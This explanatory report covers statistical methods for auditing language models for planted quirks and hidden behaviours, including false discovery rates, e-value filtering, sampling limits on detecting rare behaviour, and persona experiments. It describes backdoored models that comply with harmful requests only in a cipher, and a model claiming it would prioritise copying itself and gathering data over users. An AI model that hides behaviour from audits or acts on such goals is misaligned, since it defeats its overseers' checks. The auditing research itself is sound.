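- For which dishes does it write a longer recipe in French than in English?
- When does it answer without hedging words?
- When does it draw cats of certain colours disproportionately often?
- When does it draw right-handed people disproportionately often?
- When does it correctly mirror a visual pattern across a vertical axis?

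Versions of Gemini, GPT and Claude carried out the search. The team tried five methods from earlier work, including an agent modelled on the one in AuditBench. The simplest was to ask the target model to describe its own behaviour. Uniform probing covered a fixed list of topics, and repeated-sample probing did the same with several samples per query. Adaptive red teaming involved writing unusual queries in response to earlier answers. In all five methods, a language model judged which patterns were real, with no statistical test.

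Nobody had planted anything in these models, so the team had no answer key. Instead, it tried to replicate each reported pattern with 100 new queries and calculated a *p-value*, the probability of evidence at least that strong if the pattern were absent. The simplest way to turn p-values into an FDR is to call a pattern real if its p-value is 0.05 or less. But real patterns often fail this test when they are weak. In the novel-summary example, the pattern passes only if the model exceeds 100 words in at least 28 of the 100 summaries. If the model's true rate is 25%, the reported pattern is true, but it will pass only a little over a quarter of the time.

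For their main figures, Madras and colleagues used the Storey estimator. When a pattern is absent, its p-value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so about half of such p-values exceed 0.5. Real patterns rarely produce p-values that high. Doubling the number above 0.5 therefore gives an estimate of how many patterns are false. If three of ten reported patterns have p-values above 0.5, about six are probably false, and the estimated FDR is 0.6.

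Averaged over the tasks, the five methods had FDRs of roughly 0.4 to 0.95. At the upper end, nearly everything the method reported was false. On individual tasks, FDRs ranged from 0.08 to 1.00. On the recipe task, adaptive red teaming had an FDR of 0.83 when a Gemini model ran the search and 0.08 when a Claude model did. For the AuditBench-style agent, the FDR was lower with Gemini (0.19) than with Claude (0.45). A method's FDR depends on the model that runs it and the patterns it is looking for.

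### Filtering reports with e-values

The team's first remedy was to spend half of the queries on searching and half on testing what the search had found, then keep only the patterns with enough evidence. Testing many patterns at once makes it harder to rule out false ones. If a search proposes a hundred false patterns, about five will have p-values below 0.05.

The filter converts each p-value into an *e-value*, a non-negative number that averages at most 1 when the pattern is absent. An e-value is like the payout from a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis that the pattern is absent, at odds that are fair or worse if that hypothesis is true. A payout of 40 dollars is good evidence that the hypothesis is false. The conversion is E = κp^(κ − 1), where the tester picks κ between 0 and 1 in advance. With κ = 0.5, this becomes E = 0.5/√p, so a p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5 and a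 p-value of 0.25 gives an e-value of 1.

A pipeline can multiply the e-values from successive rounds of fresh queries. For example, three rounds with e-values of 2.5, 5 and 2.5 give a combined e-value of about 31. The pipeline can therefore gather more evidence on a promising pattern without invalidating the test, which p-values don't allow as simply.

The selection rule, called eBH, then works as follows:

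1. Choose the highest acceptable FDR, α, and a number K that is at least as large as the number of patterns to be tested.
2. Rank the patterns from the largest e-value to the smallest.
3. For each rank k, calculate the required e-value, K/(αk).
4. Find the lowest-ranked pattern whose e-value meets its requirement, and report it together with every pattern ranked above it.

Here is an invented example with five patterns, α = 0.1 and κ = 0.5.

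| Rank (k) | p-value | e-value | Required if K = 5 | Required if K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00016 | 40 | 50 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.00028 | 30 | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 0.00077 | 18 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 5 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.6 | 10 | 20 |

With K = 5, the third pattern is the lowest-ranked one to meet its requirement, so the pipeline reports the first three. The top pattern is included even though 40 is less than 50, because the evidence for the next two makes a longer report safe. The pipeline leaves out the fourth, although its p-value of 0.01 would be a clear result if it were the only pattern tested.

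The proof adds up what each false pattern contributes to the false discovery proportion, which is 1/k in a report of k patterns. A pattern is reported only if its e-value E is at least K/(αk), so 1/k is at most αE/K. For a false pattern, E averages at most 1, so each false pattern contributes at most α/K on average. There are at most K false patterns, so the expected false discovery proportion is at most α. The proof doesn't require the patterns to be independent, which is useful because a pipeline's findings often overlap.

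The rule's weakness is that the tester has to fix K, the number of patterns to allow for, in advance. If the tester allows for ten patterns and the pipeline tests only five, every requirement doubles and nothing in the example passes, as the last column of the table shows. If the pipeline could keep adding patterns in response to the evidence, setting K to the number actually tested would invalidate the proof, because K would then depend on the e-values.

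Madras and colleagues' method, DISCO (Discovery through Iterative Search with Coarsened E-processes), largely avoids this problem. It picks a pattern, queries the target model, updates the pattern's running e-value and repeats. In its strict form, the part that picks the next pattern doesn't receive the target model's outputs, only which of a few broad bands each e-value falls in. The strict form also stops testing a pattern after three rounds, or sooner if the e-value reaches 50. With these restrictions, DISCO can use the number of patterns actually tested, though this requires a small adjustment to the guarantee.

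The table gives average results on the text tasks. A pattern counts as "confirmed" if it replicated with a p-value of 0.05 or less. The target for the filtered methods was a false discovery rate (FDR) of 0.1. The FDRs come from the Storey estimator, so they don't exactly match the counts.

| Method | Reported | Confirmed | FDR | Reported with filter | Confirmed with filter | FDR with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
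| Asking the target model | 7.5 | 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Uniform probing | 6.0 | 1.3 | 0.70 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| Repeated-sample probing | 7.5 | 2.2 | 0.63 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.02 |
| Adaptive red teaming | 7.5 | 3.1 | 0.45 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 0.00 |
| AuditBench-style agent | 7.5 | 4.0 | 0.27 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 0.02 |
| DISCO | – | – | – | 7.4 | 7.1 | 0.00 |

The filter seems worth using for the better methods, even though it removed an average of 36% of true discoveries. On the text tasks, the AuditBench-style agent lost about a quarter of its confirmed patterns, but almost everything it still reported was true. DISCO did better than any of the filtered methods, with about seven confirmed patterns. On the mirror-image task, however, it confirmed about one pattern per run, while the unfiltered agent confirmed just over two but also reported many false ones.

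The guarantee also depends on whether the queries can properly test each pattern. On the task about right-handed people, some filtered methods had FDRs of 0.2 to 0.3, well above the target. Madras and colleagues suspect that the baseline methods sometimes proposed patterns that didn't allow a valid test. They also note that a pattern may hold only for the kind of prompt used to test it. A "true" pattern in these results is one that replicated under similar conditions, and users won't necessarily encounter it.

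The trade-off between false finds and missed ones is clearest in the team's artificial search problem, where the true "behaviours" are known. A less strict method, which limited the chance of error for each pattern separately, covered the largest share of the behaviours but exceeded the permitted false discovery rate (FDR).

### False alarms on quirk-free models

A tester can also measure false finds by running a pipeline on a model with no planted quirk and allowing the pipeline to answer that there is nothing to find. In *Distillation for Incrimination*, the auditor had this option and 50 answers to read, but it still described a quirk in 82% of draws for the student with a quirk-free teacher and in 92% for the original Llama 3.3 70B. It concluded "no hidden quirk" in the remaining draws.

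These figures come from the paper's direct-question prompt, whose standing instructions forbade the model from denying that it had a goal. A model with no hidden goal had to make one up, and it usually claimed to be maximising user engagement. Under two other prompts without that rule, the auditor concluded in 49% and 53% of draws that the original Llama had no hidden quirk. The false alarm rate under these prompts was still about half, but much of the rate under the direct-question prompt came from the question rather than the auditor.

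Each figure also describes a single model. The draws were repeated samples from the same 200 answers, so they measure how consistently the auditor misjudged that model, but not how it would do on others. A reliable false alarm rate for quirk-free models would require testing many of them.

Some of the invented goals were alarming. When asked what it would admit if honesty had no consequences, the student with the quirk-free teacher claimed to prioritise copying itself and gathering data over helping users. An auditor would be correct to report that the model *says* this, but reporting that the model *has* this goal makes a claim about its behaviour elsewhere, which new queries could check. A test that counts confessions as finds needs to distinguish these claims, because a prompt that elicits true confessions may also elicit false ones.

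### When a real pattern counts as a false find

A report that matches no planted pattern may still be true, because it may describe the base model's behaviour or a side effect of the planting. *Distillation for Incrimination* found that some AuditBench models bring up their quirks in odd places. When asked to edit a sentence about restaurant prices, the animal-welfare model also asked where the restaurant gets its ingredients. When asked about a film set in a post-apocalyptic wasteland, the model that is sceptical of AI regulation gave a partly garbled answer that brought up congressional hearing rooms. An agent could truthfully report that this model produces garbled text, but AuditBench's instructions rule that out as an answer.

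In a cleaner example, Kempf and colleagues compared the chat model Qwen 2.5 7B with a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Both of their methods reported the harmful advice. One also reported that the fine-tuned model's answers were much shorter, and a count confirmed this, with an average of 68 tokens against 496 for the original model. If only the planted behaviour counted as a find, the report about length would be a false find, and the method that found more would have the lower precision.

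The tester can avoid overstating the error rate by sorting reports into three groups. Suppose a pipeline makes ten distinct reports about a model with one planted pattern. One matches the pattern, four others hold up on fresh queries, and five don't. Counting every mismatch as false gives an error rate of 0.9, but only half of the reports are wrong. Comparing the model with a matched control that has no planted pattern can then help show which of the four other behaviours came from the planting.

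Reports that fail on fresh queries are best called unconfirmed, unless the test was strong enough to detect an effect of the size claimed. Some of them may describe a real pattern but leave out the situation that triggers it.

### Judging reports without an answer key

When nobody knows the true differences between two models, testers can still judge the quality of the reported differences. Kempf and colleagues propose assessing them for generalisation, interestingness and a suitable level of abstraction.

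To measure generalisation, they test each reported difference on 500 prompts the method hasn't seen. For each prompt, a judge reads both models' answers and decides whether the reported behaviour is stronger in one model, stronger in the other or absent from both. *Frequency* is the share of prompts on which the judge finds the behaviour stronger in either model. *Accuracy* is the share of those prompts on which that model is the one named in the report. The report that the fine-tuned Qwen gives harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%, or 17 of the 500 prompts.

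Earlier work gave each report a single score by subtracting the share of prompts on which it points to the wrong model from the share on which it points to the right one. Kempf and colleagues object that this gives very different reports the same score. A behaviour that appears on 4% of prompts, always in the model named, scores 0.04 and could be a rare and serious fault. A behaviour that appears on every prompt but belongs to the named model only 52% of the time also scores 0.04 (0.52 − 0.48), although the report is barely more accurate than chance.

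Three language models rate each report's interestingness and abstraction from 1 to 5, and the team averages their ratings. A report that only restates the prompt or describes superficial formatting is of little interest. A report can also be too specific to be useful, such as "uses the pipe character more often", or too abstract, such as "produces better responses". Kempf and colleagues find the absolute scores hard to interpret and use them only to rank methods. They also record an acceptance rate, the share of a method's reports that the judge accepts on the same data they came from. A low acceptance rate suggests that the method reports patterns that aren't in the data.

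These measures cover some problems that recall doesn't. A pipeline could find every planted pattern but report them among many trivial findings, or describe them too vaguely for a developer to act on. Researchers can also check the judge's frequency estimates against a direct count. In the Gemini comparison, the share of answers containing a table rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the judge estimated the frequency of the reported difference at 11.4%.

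But all of them grade only the reports that a method makes, so a method that makes one excellent report and misses fifty other differences can get top marks. For example, one method reported that the model fine-tuned to assume its user is a woman states more falsehoods. This report scored 72% for accuracy and 26.5% for frequency. Those are respectable scores for a useful finding, but they don't show that the method missed the assumption about gender.

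## How does detection depend on how often the pattern occurs?

A pipeline that only reads outputs can't detect a pattern that appears in none of them, so how often the planted pattern occurs limits recall, however good the analysis is.

### The sampling ceiling

Suppose each output shows the pattern with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that a single output lacks it is 1 − *p*, and the probability that all *n* outputs lack it is (1 − *p*)^n. The chance that the sample contains the pattern at all is therefore

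P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a pattern occurs in 1% of outputs, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one case, and a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance requires about 3/*p* outputs, where *p* is the pattern's rate. That is 60 outputs at a rate of 5% and 3,000 at 0.1%.

This probability is the first factor in the earlier formula for recall, so recall can't exceed it. Apart from lucky guesses, a pipeline that reads 100 outputs can't have a recall above 63% for a pattern with a rate of 1%, even if every later step is perfect. The AuditBench model that gushes over Anthropic researchers had a planted rate of 0.0018 in the earlier example. A sample of 1,000 of its outputs would have an 83% chance of containing the behaviour, but would contain fewer than two cases on average. An agent with the right hunch can raise *p* by steering the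 conversation towards the trigger.

The formula assumes independent outputs, but real samples often aren't independent. Suppose a pattern has an overall rate of 1% because the model always shows it on one prompt in a hundred and never on the rest. If a tester collects one answer to each of a hundred randomly chosen prompts, the pattern will appear in the sample 63% of the time. If the tester instead collects ten answers to each of ten prompts, it will appear only 9.6% of the time, because only ten prompts have been drawn. Repeated answers are as good as new prompts only when the behaviour varies at random from one answer to the next.

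A pattern's frequency can differ greatly between settings. *Propensity Inference* (2026) measures how often models behave in unsanctioned ways across 11 test environments. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 532 of 8,307 samples (6.4%), all in two of the environments. The other nine produced no cases in 2,794 samples, whereas independent draws at 6.4% would have produced about 180. A tester who had used only those nine environments would have put the rate below about 0.1% by the rule of thumb.

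### One occurrence is rarely enough

Any twenty answers from a chatbot contain many oddities that appear only once. A language model that reads them and writes a single hypothesis has little basis for choosing the planted oddity over the others unless it recurs. The table gives the chance that a sample of 20 independent outputs contains the planted pattern at least once and at least three times.

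| Planted rate | At least one case in 20 | At least three cases in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 64% | 8% |
| 10% | 88% | 32% |
| 20% | 99% | 79% |

The threshold of three is only illustrative, since a bizarre output might need no repetition and a mild one might need ten. But requiring repetition lowers the ceiling a lot. For a pattern with a rate of 5%, the ceiling is 64% if the hypothesis writer needs one case and 8% if the writer needs three. It takes 124 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing the pattern at least three times, about twice as many as for seeing it at least once.

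Dividing outputs into small groups can waste evidence. The pipeline of Pope and colleagues reads about 20 pairs of answers in each context. If a pattern occurred in 5% of the altered model's answers in every context, it would appear about 35 times across 35 contexts, but on average fewer than three of those contexts would contain it three or more times. A reader that saw all 700 answers at once would, at least in principle, have much more evidence of the pattern.

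However, the same grouping of prompts by topic helps if the pattern is concentrated in one topic. Suppose it appears in 60% of the answers on that topic and in no others, for an overall rate of 1.7%. Twenty answers drawn from the whole set would contain three cases less than 1% of the time, while twenty drawn from that topic would contain about twelve.

### When the behaviour already occurs

The behaviour discussed so far never occurs in the original model, so a single case is a sign of planting. But many patterns of interest are increases in something ordinary models also do, such as flattering the user. For these, a pipeline has to establish that the altered model does it more often than the original.

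Let *b* be the baseline rate and *r* the rate in the altered model. The number of outputs needed from each model is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [b(1 − b) + r(1 − r)] / (r − b)²

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, which carries a 5% risk of a false alarm when the two rates are equal. The 0.84 comes from requiring 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The terms in square brackets measure how much the two observed shares fluctuate from sample to sample. Telling a rate of 15% from a baseline of 10% takes 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 680 outputs per model. With only 100, the test would detect the difference less than a fifth of the time.

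The next table compares this with an unmistakable pattern that has no baseline, using an 80% chance of success in both columns.

| Percentage points added by planting | Outputs for at least one case, no baseline | Outputs per model, 10% baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 200 |
| 5 | 32 | 680 |
| 2 | 80 | 3,800 |
| 1 | 161 | 14,700 |

If the behaviour never occurs without the planted pattern, the required sample size is proportional to 1/*p*, where *p* is the rate at which the pattern occurs, so halving the rate doubles the sample. If the behaviour is already common, the sample size is proportional to one over the squared difference between the rates with and without the pattern, so halving that difference roughly quadruples the sample. For a pattern that adds one percentage point, the baseline makes the required sample about ninety times as large.

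Many real cases fall between these two scaling laws. If both rates are small and *d* is the difference between them, the formula simplifies to n ≈ 7.85 × (2b + d) / d². This is close to 7.85/*d* when *d* is much larger than 2*b*, and close to 15.7*b*/*d*² when *d* is much smaller. In the earlier mixtures of flattering and ordinary outputs, the original model flattered 2% of the time. Detecting the extra flattery takes about 45 outputs per side when 20% of the outputs come from the altered model, 320 when 5% do, and 4,800 when 1% do. A fourfold drop in the altered model's share, from 20% to 5%, therefore requires about seven times as many outputs, and a fivefold drop, from 5% to 1%, requires about fifteen times as many.

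Sampling also cannot establish that a baseline is exactly zero. If a clean control shows no case of the behaviour in a thousand outputs, its true rate could still plausibly be 0.3%, by the same rule of thumb as before. A few cases in several thousand outputs from the altered model would then be weak evidence that its rate is higher.

Correlation between answers to the same prompt also increases the sample needed. If a tester takes *m* answers per prompt and any two of them have a correlation of *ρ*, the sample needs to be about 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large. Ten answers per prompt with a correlation of 0.2 would increase a sample of 680 to about 1,900. Giving both models the same prompts offsets some of this increase, because a prompt that tends to produce flattery then affects both models' results.

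### Testing thousands of candidates

The figure of 680 applies when the tester already knows which behaviour to count. A discovery pipeline starts without that information, so it has to consider many candidates and allow for differences that arise by chance. Anthropic reports that a single run of its model-comparison tool can surface thousands of features, of which only a small fraction may matter.

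*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used 61,521 labelled features. If two models didn't differ, testing that many features at the 5% level would produce about 3,100 false alarms. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of candidates to keep the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%. The table shows how this correction increases the sample size needed to detect a planted pattern that raises a behaviour from 10% to 15%, again with 80% power.

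| Candidates tested | p-value required for each | Outputs per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 680 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 1,630 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 2,090 |
| 61,521 | 0.0000008 | 2,900 |

Testing over sixty thousand candidates instead of one multiplies the required sample by just over four, about the same increase as halving the difference to be detected. Testing many candidates is therefore a fairly efficient way to look for things that nobody thought of. Controlling the false discovery rate (FDR) usually requires an even smaller sample when many of the candidates are real.

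This calculation assumes that the same set of outputs can be used to test every candidate, as when a program checks each text for all the features at once. It is less favourable for a pipeline that has to send the target model new queries for each pattern. With 3,000 queries, such a pipeline can test 100 patterns with 30 queries each, or ten patterns with 300 each. Madras and colleagues used rounds of 30 queries in their artificial search problem. They deliberately made the true "behaviours" sparse, and all the methods they compared found only a small share of them.

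### Counting features instead of reading texts

The method of Jiang and colleagues checks thousands of candidates against the same texts. It runs each text through a reader model, Llama 3.3 70B, and uses a sparse autoencoder to record which features activate anywhere in the text. A language model gave each feature a short label, such as "casual/cool slang and informal speech patterns", after comparing phrases that activate the feature with phrases that don't. The result is a table with a row for each text and a column for each feature.

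The method compares two sets of texts by calculating the share of each that activates a feature, then ranks the features by the difference. In comparisons of real models, it keeps at most 200 features, writes new labels for them and has a language model condense these into up to ten hypotheses. It drops any feature whose frequency differs by less than three percentage points, so it would miss a planted pattern that adds less than that, however many outputs it processed. The flattery mixture with 5% altered outputs adds 4.4 points and could pass this threshold, but the mixture with 1% adds only 0.9.

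Requiring a minimum difference does not replace a significance test. Suppose half of all texts contain a feature, and the pipeline reads 1,000 independent texts from each of two identical models. The two observed shares would differ by more than three percentage points about 18% of the time. Jiang and colleagues reduce this problem by having a judge check each final hypothesis against every response, and count the hypothesis as valid if the frequencies differ by more than one percentage point.

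The team first tested the comparison on known differences. It compared film descriptions from one genre with those from other genres, and a model's ordinary answers with its answers in a particular tone, such as sarcastic or conspiratorial. GPT-5 scored how well the top five features matched the true difference, with 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for neither. The average was 0.75 for genres and 0.80 for tones. As a baseline, GPT-5 read both sets and described the main difference in a sentence. These descriptions scored 0.90 for genres and 0.78 for tones.

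The features had no clear advantage here, even with five chances to match against a single sentence. These tests also provide little evidence about rare patterns, since the known difference applied to nearly every text in the altered set. Kempf and colleagues likewise found that an improved method based on language models performed about as well as one based on a sparse autoencoder.

Large differences between real models also tend to show up with more than one method. When Jiang and colleagues compared Grok-4 with nine other models, the features showed that it ended its answers with an offer of further help 46 percentage points more often than the next-highest model. A second method, in which a language model noted differences and the notes were then clustered, found the same habit and a difference of the same size. It used 27.5 million tokens on this group of comparisons, while the features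 used 3.5 million. Using fewer tokens matters for rare patterns because the same budget then covers a larger sample, which raises the highest detection rate a method can reach.

### Planting rare combinations

The features did better in a test with rare material. Jiang and colleagues took 990 texts from the Pile, a large collection of varied writing, and added ten texts, 1% of the total, that a language model had written to contain an unusual combination of traits. The combinations were Croatian with lots of emojis, baseball rules explained in slang, and conservative economic opinions in academic prose. The paper doesn't make clear whether each combination had its own ten texts, though the researchers planted each kind separately in their larger test.

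To find such combinations, the method looks for pairs of features that often appear in the same text although their labels have little to do with each other. It measures the association by normalised pointwise mutual information, or NPMI:

NPMI = log[P(both) / (P(first) × P(second))] / −log P(both)

The numerator compares how often the features appear together with how often they would if they were unrelated. NPMI is 0 for unrelated features and 1 for features that only ever appear together, so even a very rare pair can score highly. Suppose ten texts in 10,000 are in Croatian, all of them with emojis, and ten other texts contain emojis. The NPMI is 0.90. If 100 other texts contain emojis, it falls to 0.65, below the 0.8 threshold used in the larger test. With 100 Croatian texts, all with emojis, and the same 100 others, it rises to 0.85. A rare combination can therefore be missed if one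 of its features often appears without the other.

The feature method recovered the planted combinations from the thousand texts. It counts features, so the order of the texts doesn't affect it. For comparison, the team gave a language model all thousand texts ten times, in a different order each time, and asked for up to ten correlations between meaningfully different features, "even if small". The language model found the combinations in some orders and missed them in others, even at a temperature of zero, where its answers are least random.

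But the two methods faced different tasks. The language model had to name the combination in one of ten guesses. The feature method only had to include a relevant pair among its candidates, and the team identified relevant pairs by keywords in the labels. For the Croatian texts, "Russian" or "Slavic" counted as a match. An analyst who didn't know the answer would have to pick out the right pair from about 1.9 billion possible pairs. The paper acknowledges that this can take some manual effort.

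The method also depends on having the right features, and planting a pattern more often cannot make up for a missing one. The team repeated the test with smaller sparse autoencoders built for Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model. A version with about 65,000 features recovered some of the combinations, with much more noise. A version with about 16,000 recovered none, and it had no feature labelled as Croatian or Slavic, for instance.

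### Recall at several planted rates

Researchers seem rarely to plant the same pattern at several rates and report recall at each. Jiang and colleagues come close in an appendix, where they injected texts into a corpus of 10,000 at rates from 0.1% to 1%. The feature method could again recover the combinations. The share of its candidate pairs that were relevant rose with the rate, so an analyst had less to sift through at higher rates.

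They also divided the corpus into ten batches of 1,000 texts and asked a language model for up to ten correlations in each. The table shows in how many batches the model found each planted correlation. The economics texts count twice, because they link economics both to an academic style and to a conservative slant.

| Planted correlation | 0.2% of texts | 0.5% of texts | 1% of texts |
|---|---|---|---|
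| Croatian and emojis | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Baseball and slang | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Economics and academic style | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Economics and conservative slant | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| All four | 1 of 40 | 10 of 40 | 19 of 40 |

Pooled recall rises from 2.5% to 25% and then to 47.5% as the pattern becomes more common. Most of the misses occurred because the language model failed to detect or report the correlation among a thousand texts, not because of sampling. At a rate of 0.2%, the corpus contains 20 planted texts. If they were scattered at random, about 88% of batches would contain at least one and 32% would contain three or more. At 1%, nearly every batch would contain three or more, yet the model still missed the correlation about half the time.

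The counts are too small to show the shape of a curve, and in the Croatian row recall falls as the rate rises from 0.5% to 1%. At a 1% rate, recall ranges from one batch in ten to all ten, so the rate alone doesn't determine how hard a pattern is to find. Combining the batches helps a good deal, because at rates of 0.5% and above each of the four correlations turned up in the results of at least one batch, though someone would have to find them among up to a hundred reported correlations.

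*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) looks for combinations of personal traits that change a model's answers by more than the separate traits would predict. It reports recall by the size of the planted shift, which measures how far the answers move rather than how often a behaviour occurs. At the sizes of the main effects it found in real models, its test recovers between about half and almost all of the planted shifts, so it could easily have missed other real effects of similar size. An alternative test with a Bonferroni correction recovered more of some kinds of planted shift but had a far higher false-alarm rate.

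### Ways around the ceiling

For very rare behaviours, the direct approach takes too many outputs to be practical. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for building samplers, which efficiently produce realistic transcripts of a model showing a chosen behaviour. None of the earlier training methods it tested beat a simple baseline, which generates ordinary outputs, keeps the ones that show the behaviour and fine-tunes the model on them. That baseline still has to find its first examples by sampling, and at a rate of 0.01%, collecting a hundred would take about a million outputs. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) lists other methods for estimating the rates of rare events, including some that use the model's internal activity.

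Methods that start from a chosen behaviour are useful only when a tester already suspects that behaviour. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* is better suited to discovery because it amplifies the difference between two models to bring out rare effects of training before users encounter them. A tester would still have to measure how often any behaviour found this way occurs in the unamplified model.

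Some tools work without examples of the behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of extra weights on hundreds of models with planted behaviours. When added to another model fine-tuned from the same original model, these weights make it describe what it has learned. They tested this on nine models that had learned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher but behaved normally in plain text. In a sample of answers to plain-text prompts, the planted rate and the ceiling would both be essentially zero.

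The adapter's answers nevertheless led to a correct description in 57.8% of runs, with five guesses per run, and to at least one success for seven of the nine models. The descriptions mentioned the compliance but never the cipher. Such reports also need checking, because when the team applied an adapter to AuditBench models, which don't hide their abilities, 15.8% of the responses still claimed that the models did something similar.

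## How does detection depend on how subtle the pattern is?

A pipeline can fail to report a pattern that appears in every output it reads, because no single output looks unusual. Researchers call such patterns subtle, but they use the word for three different problems.

A pattern is *faint* if an output that shows it barely differs from an ordinary one. For example, a model that makes its answers 3% longer shows a faint pattern, even though the pattern is easy to describe. A pattern is *hard to name* if the outputs clearly differ but the difference is abstract, so readers notice something odd and describe it wrongly. A pattern is *innocent-looking* if readers see the behaviour but take it for good conduct, as they might when a chatbot recommends a decent laptop.

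### Measuring faintness

The usual measure of subtlety is the AUC, or "area under the curve". A scorer, which may be a language model, rates how well each output fits a description of the pattern. The AUC is the probability that a random output of the altered model scores higher than a random output of the original, with ties counting as half. If three altered outputs score 80, 60 and 40, and three original ones score 70, 30 and 20, the altered output scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairings, so the AUC is 0.78. An AUC of 0.5 is what chance would give, and 1 means that every altered output scores higher than every original one.

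AUC can't measure the other two problems, because both depend on how a reader interprets the outputs. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) changed models' internal features to shift their personality traits, then checked whether human and language-model raters could recognise the shifts. Human raters were right 98% of the time for conscientiousness but only 30% for openness, while language-model raters were right 94% and 50% of the time. The paper also notes that an automatic measure of similarity between a text and a trait's description may not distinguish discussing openness from being open. The choice of pipeline also matters here, because Kempf and colleagues found that their improved language-model method typically reported more abstract differences than the one based on a sparse autoencoder.

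Innocent-looking patterns are a problem mainly for tools that search for misconduct. Petri's default scenarios and scoring rules target harmful behaviour such as deception. Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) planted a fondness for owls in one model and for the soft drink Fanta in another in *Distill to Detect*, and had to write new guidelines and scoring rules before testing Petri on them. A pipeline that compares two models is less affected because it looks for differences of any kind, but whoever reads its output still has to decide which differences matter.

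### Thirty-six conspicuous personas

The persona experiment of Pope and colleagues measured both how faint the pattern was and whether the hypotheses named it. The original model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the altered model was the same one with the hidden survey instruction. The prompts came from Persona, a collection of statements grouped by trait, such as an interest in music or a belief in gun rights. Each prompt asked whether the model would say a given statement, and each of the 36 traits formed one context. GPT-5 wrote hypotheses of up to about 100 words each and was instructed to favour differences in content over differences in style or formatting. A cheaper model, Qwen3-Next-80B, then made 80 blind judgments per hypothesis, half on each model's answers, scoring from 0 to 100 how well each answer fitted the description of one model rather than the other. A Mann–Whitney test,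 which compares the ranks of two sets of scores, checked whether the scores separated the two models better than chance (an AUC above 0.5). Gemini 2.5 Pro then compared the surviving hypotheses with the persona.

Nearly every context produced a hypothesis that passed, but only 65% produced one that matched the persona. The hypotheses that passed had a mean AUC of 0.94 on answers from their own context and 0.88 on answers from other contexts. Two of the researchers checked the judge by rating 60 hypotheses themselves. The judge's ratings matched one researcher's on 83% of the hypotheses and the other's on 77%, and the two researchers' ratings matched each other on 77%, so the judge was about as reliable as a person.

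Hypotheses that matched the persona had a mean AUC of 0.96, and those that didn't had 0.90. So in the contexts where the pipeline missed the persona, the two models' answers were usually easy to tell apart, but the pipeline had trouble identifying how they differed. Part of the 0.90 probably comes from the survey instruction, since a hypothesis that mentioned only the altered model's human manner would separate the models well without identifying the persona.

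These patterns were about as easy to detect as planted patterns get. The instruction accompanied every prompt, and the team chose 36 concrete personas from 135 categories because not all the categories show up reliably in open-ended text. With 80 judgments, a hypothesis needs an AUC of about 0.72 to pass, even by the paper's cautious planning estimate. Nearly all hypotheses passed and recovery per run was 100%, so the results were near the test's ceiling.

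### Which personas and contexts were harder

The averages hide large differences between personas. The table gives examples from the paper's appendix. The middle column is the share of contexts whose hypotheses matched the persona when it was planted. The last column is the share of the other planted personas that the pipeline could identify using this persona's statements as prompts.

| Persona | Contexts that revealed it | Personas its statements revealed |
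|---|---|---|
| Wants to influence the world | 88% | 59% |
| Hindu | 86% | 50% |
| Wants a large following | 66% | 95% |
| Politically conservative | 61% | 41% |
| Atheist | 48% | 47% |
| Supports gun rights | 46% | 80% |
| Wants to be more intelligent | 43% | 62% |
| Against immigration | 38% | 81% |
| Against LGBTQ rights | 10% | 87% |

Pope and colleagues give two reasons for the low figures. The model was probably reluctant to express opposition to LGBTQ rights or immigration. It did adopt the personas of the atheist and the supporter of gun rights, but these showed only when a statement touched on the relevant subject, so more varied prompts would help detect them. Both reasons concern how often a persona showed, so the hardest cases in this experiment seem to have been difficult because the persona rarely showed, not because it was faint when it did.

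The order is different in the last column. Statements against LGBTQ rights worked poorly as the basis for a persona but well as prompts, perhaps because almost any persona has to take a position on them. As prompts, statements about conservative politics revealed fewer than half of the personas. A tester looking for faint patterns can't assume that the prompts closest to a suspected trait are the most revealing in general.

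The choice of persona accounted for 81.5% of the variation in recovery, and differences between repeated runs accounted for 0.7%. The average of 65% is therefore stable for these 36 personas, but a test with different personas could easily give a very different figure.

### The same pipeline on three real changes

Pope and colleagues also ran the pipeline on three pairs of models that differed in ways nobody had fully specified. In the first, DeepSeek had trained Llama 3.1 8B on the written reasoning of its R1 model. In the second, the team changed ten stored facts in Llama 3 8B by editing its weights directly. The third pair was Llama 2 7B and a version that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter.

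The team used three sets of prompts: the Persona statements, the openings of Wikipedia sentences from the BOLD collection, and TruthfulQA questions that invite common misconceptions. The table shows the number of hypotheses that passed the statistical test, averaged over three runs.

| Change | Judgments per hypothesis | Persona (of 135) | BOLD (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
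| Training on reasoning | 120 | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Editing ten facts | 200 | 41 | 37 | 13 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 400 | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

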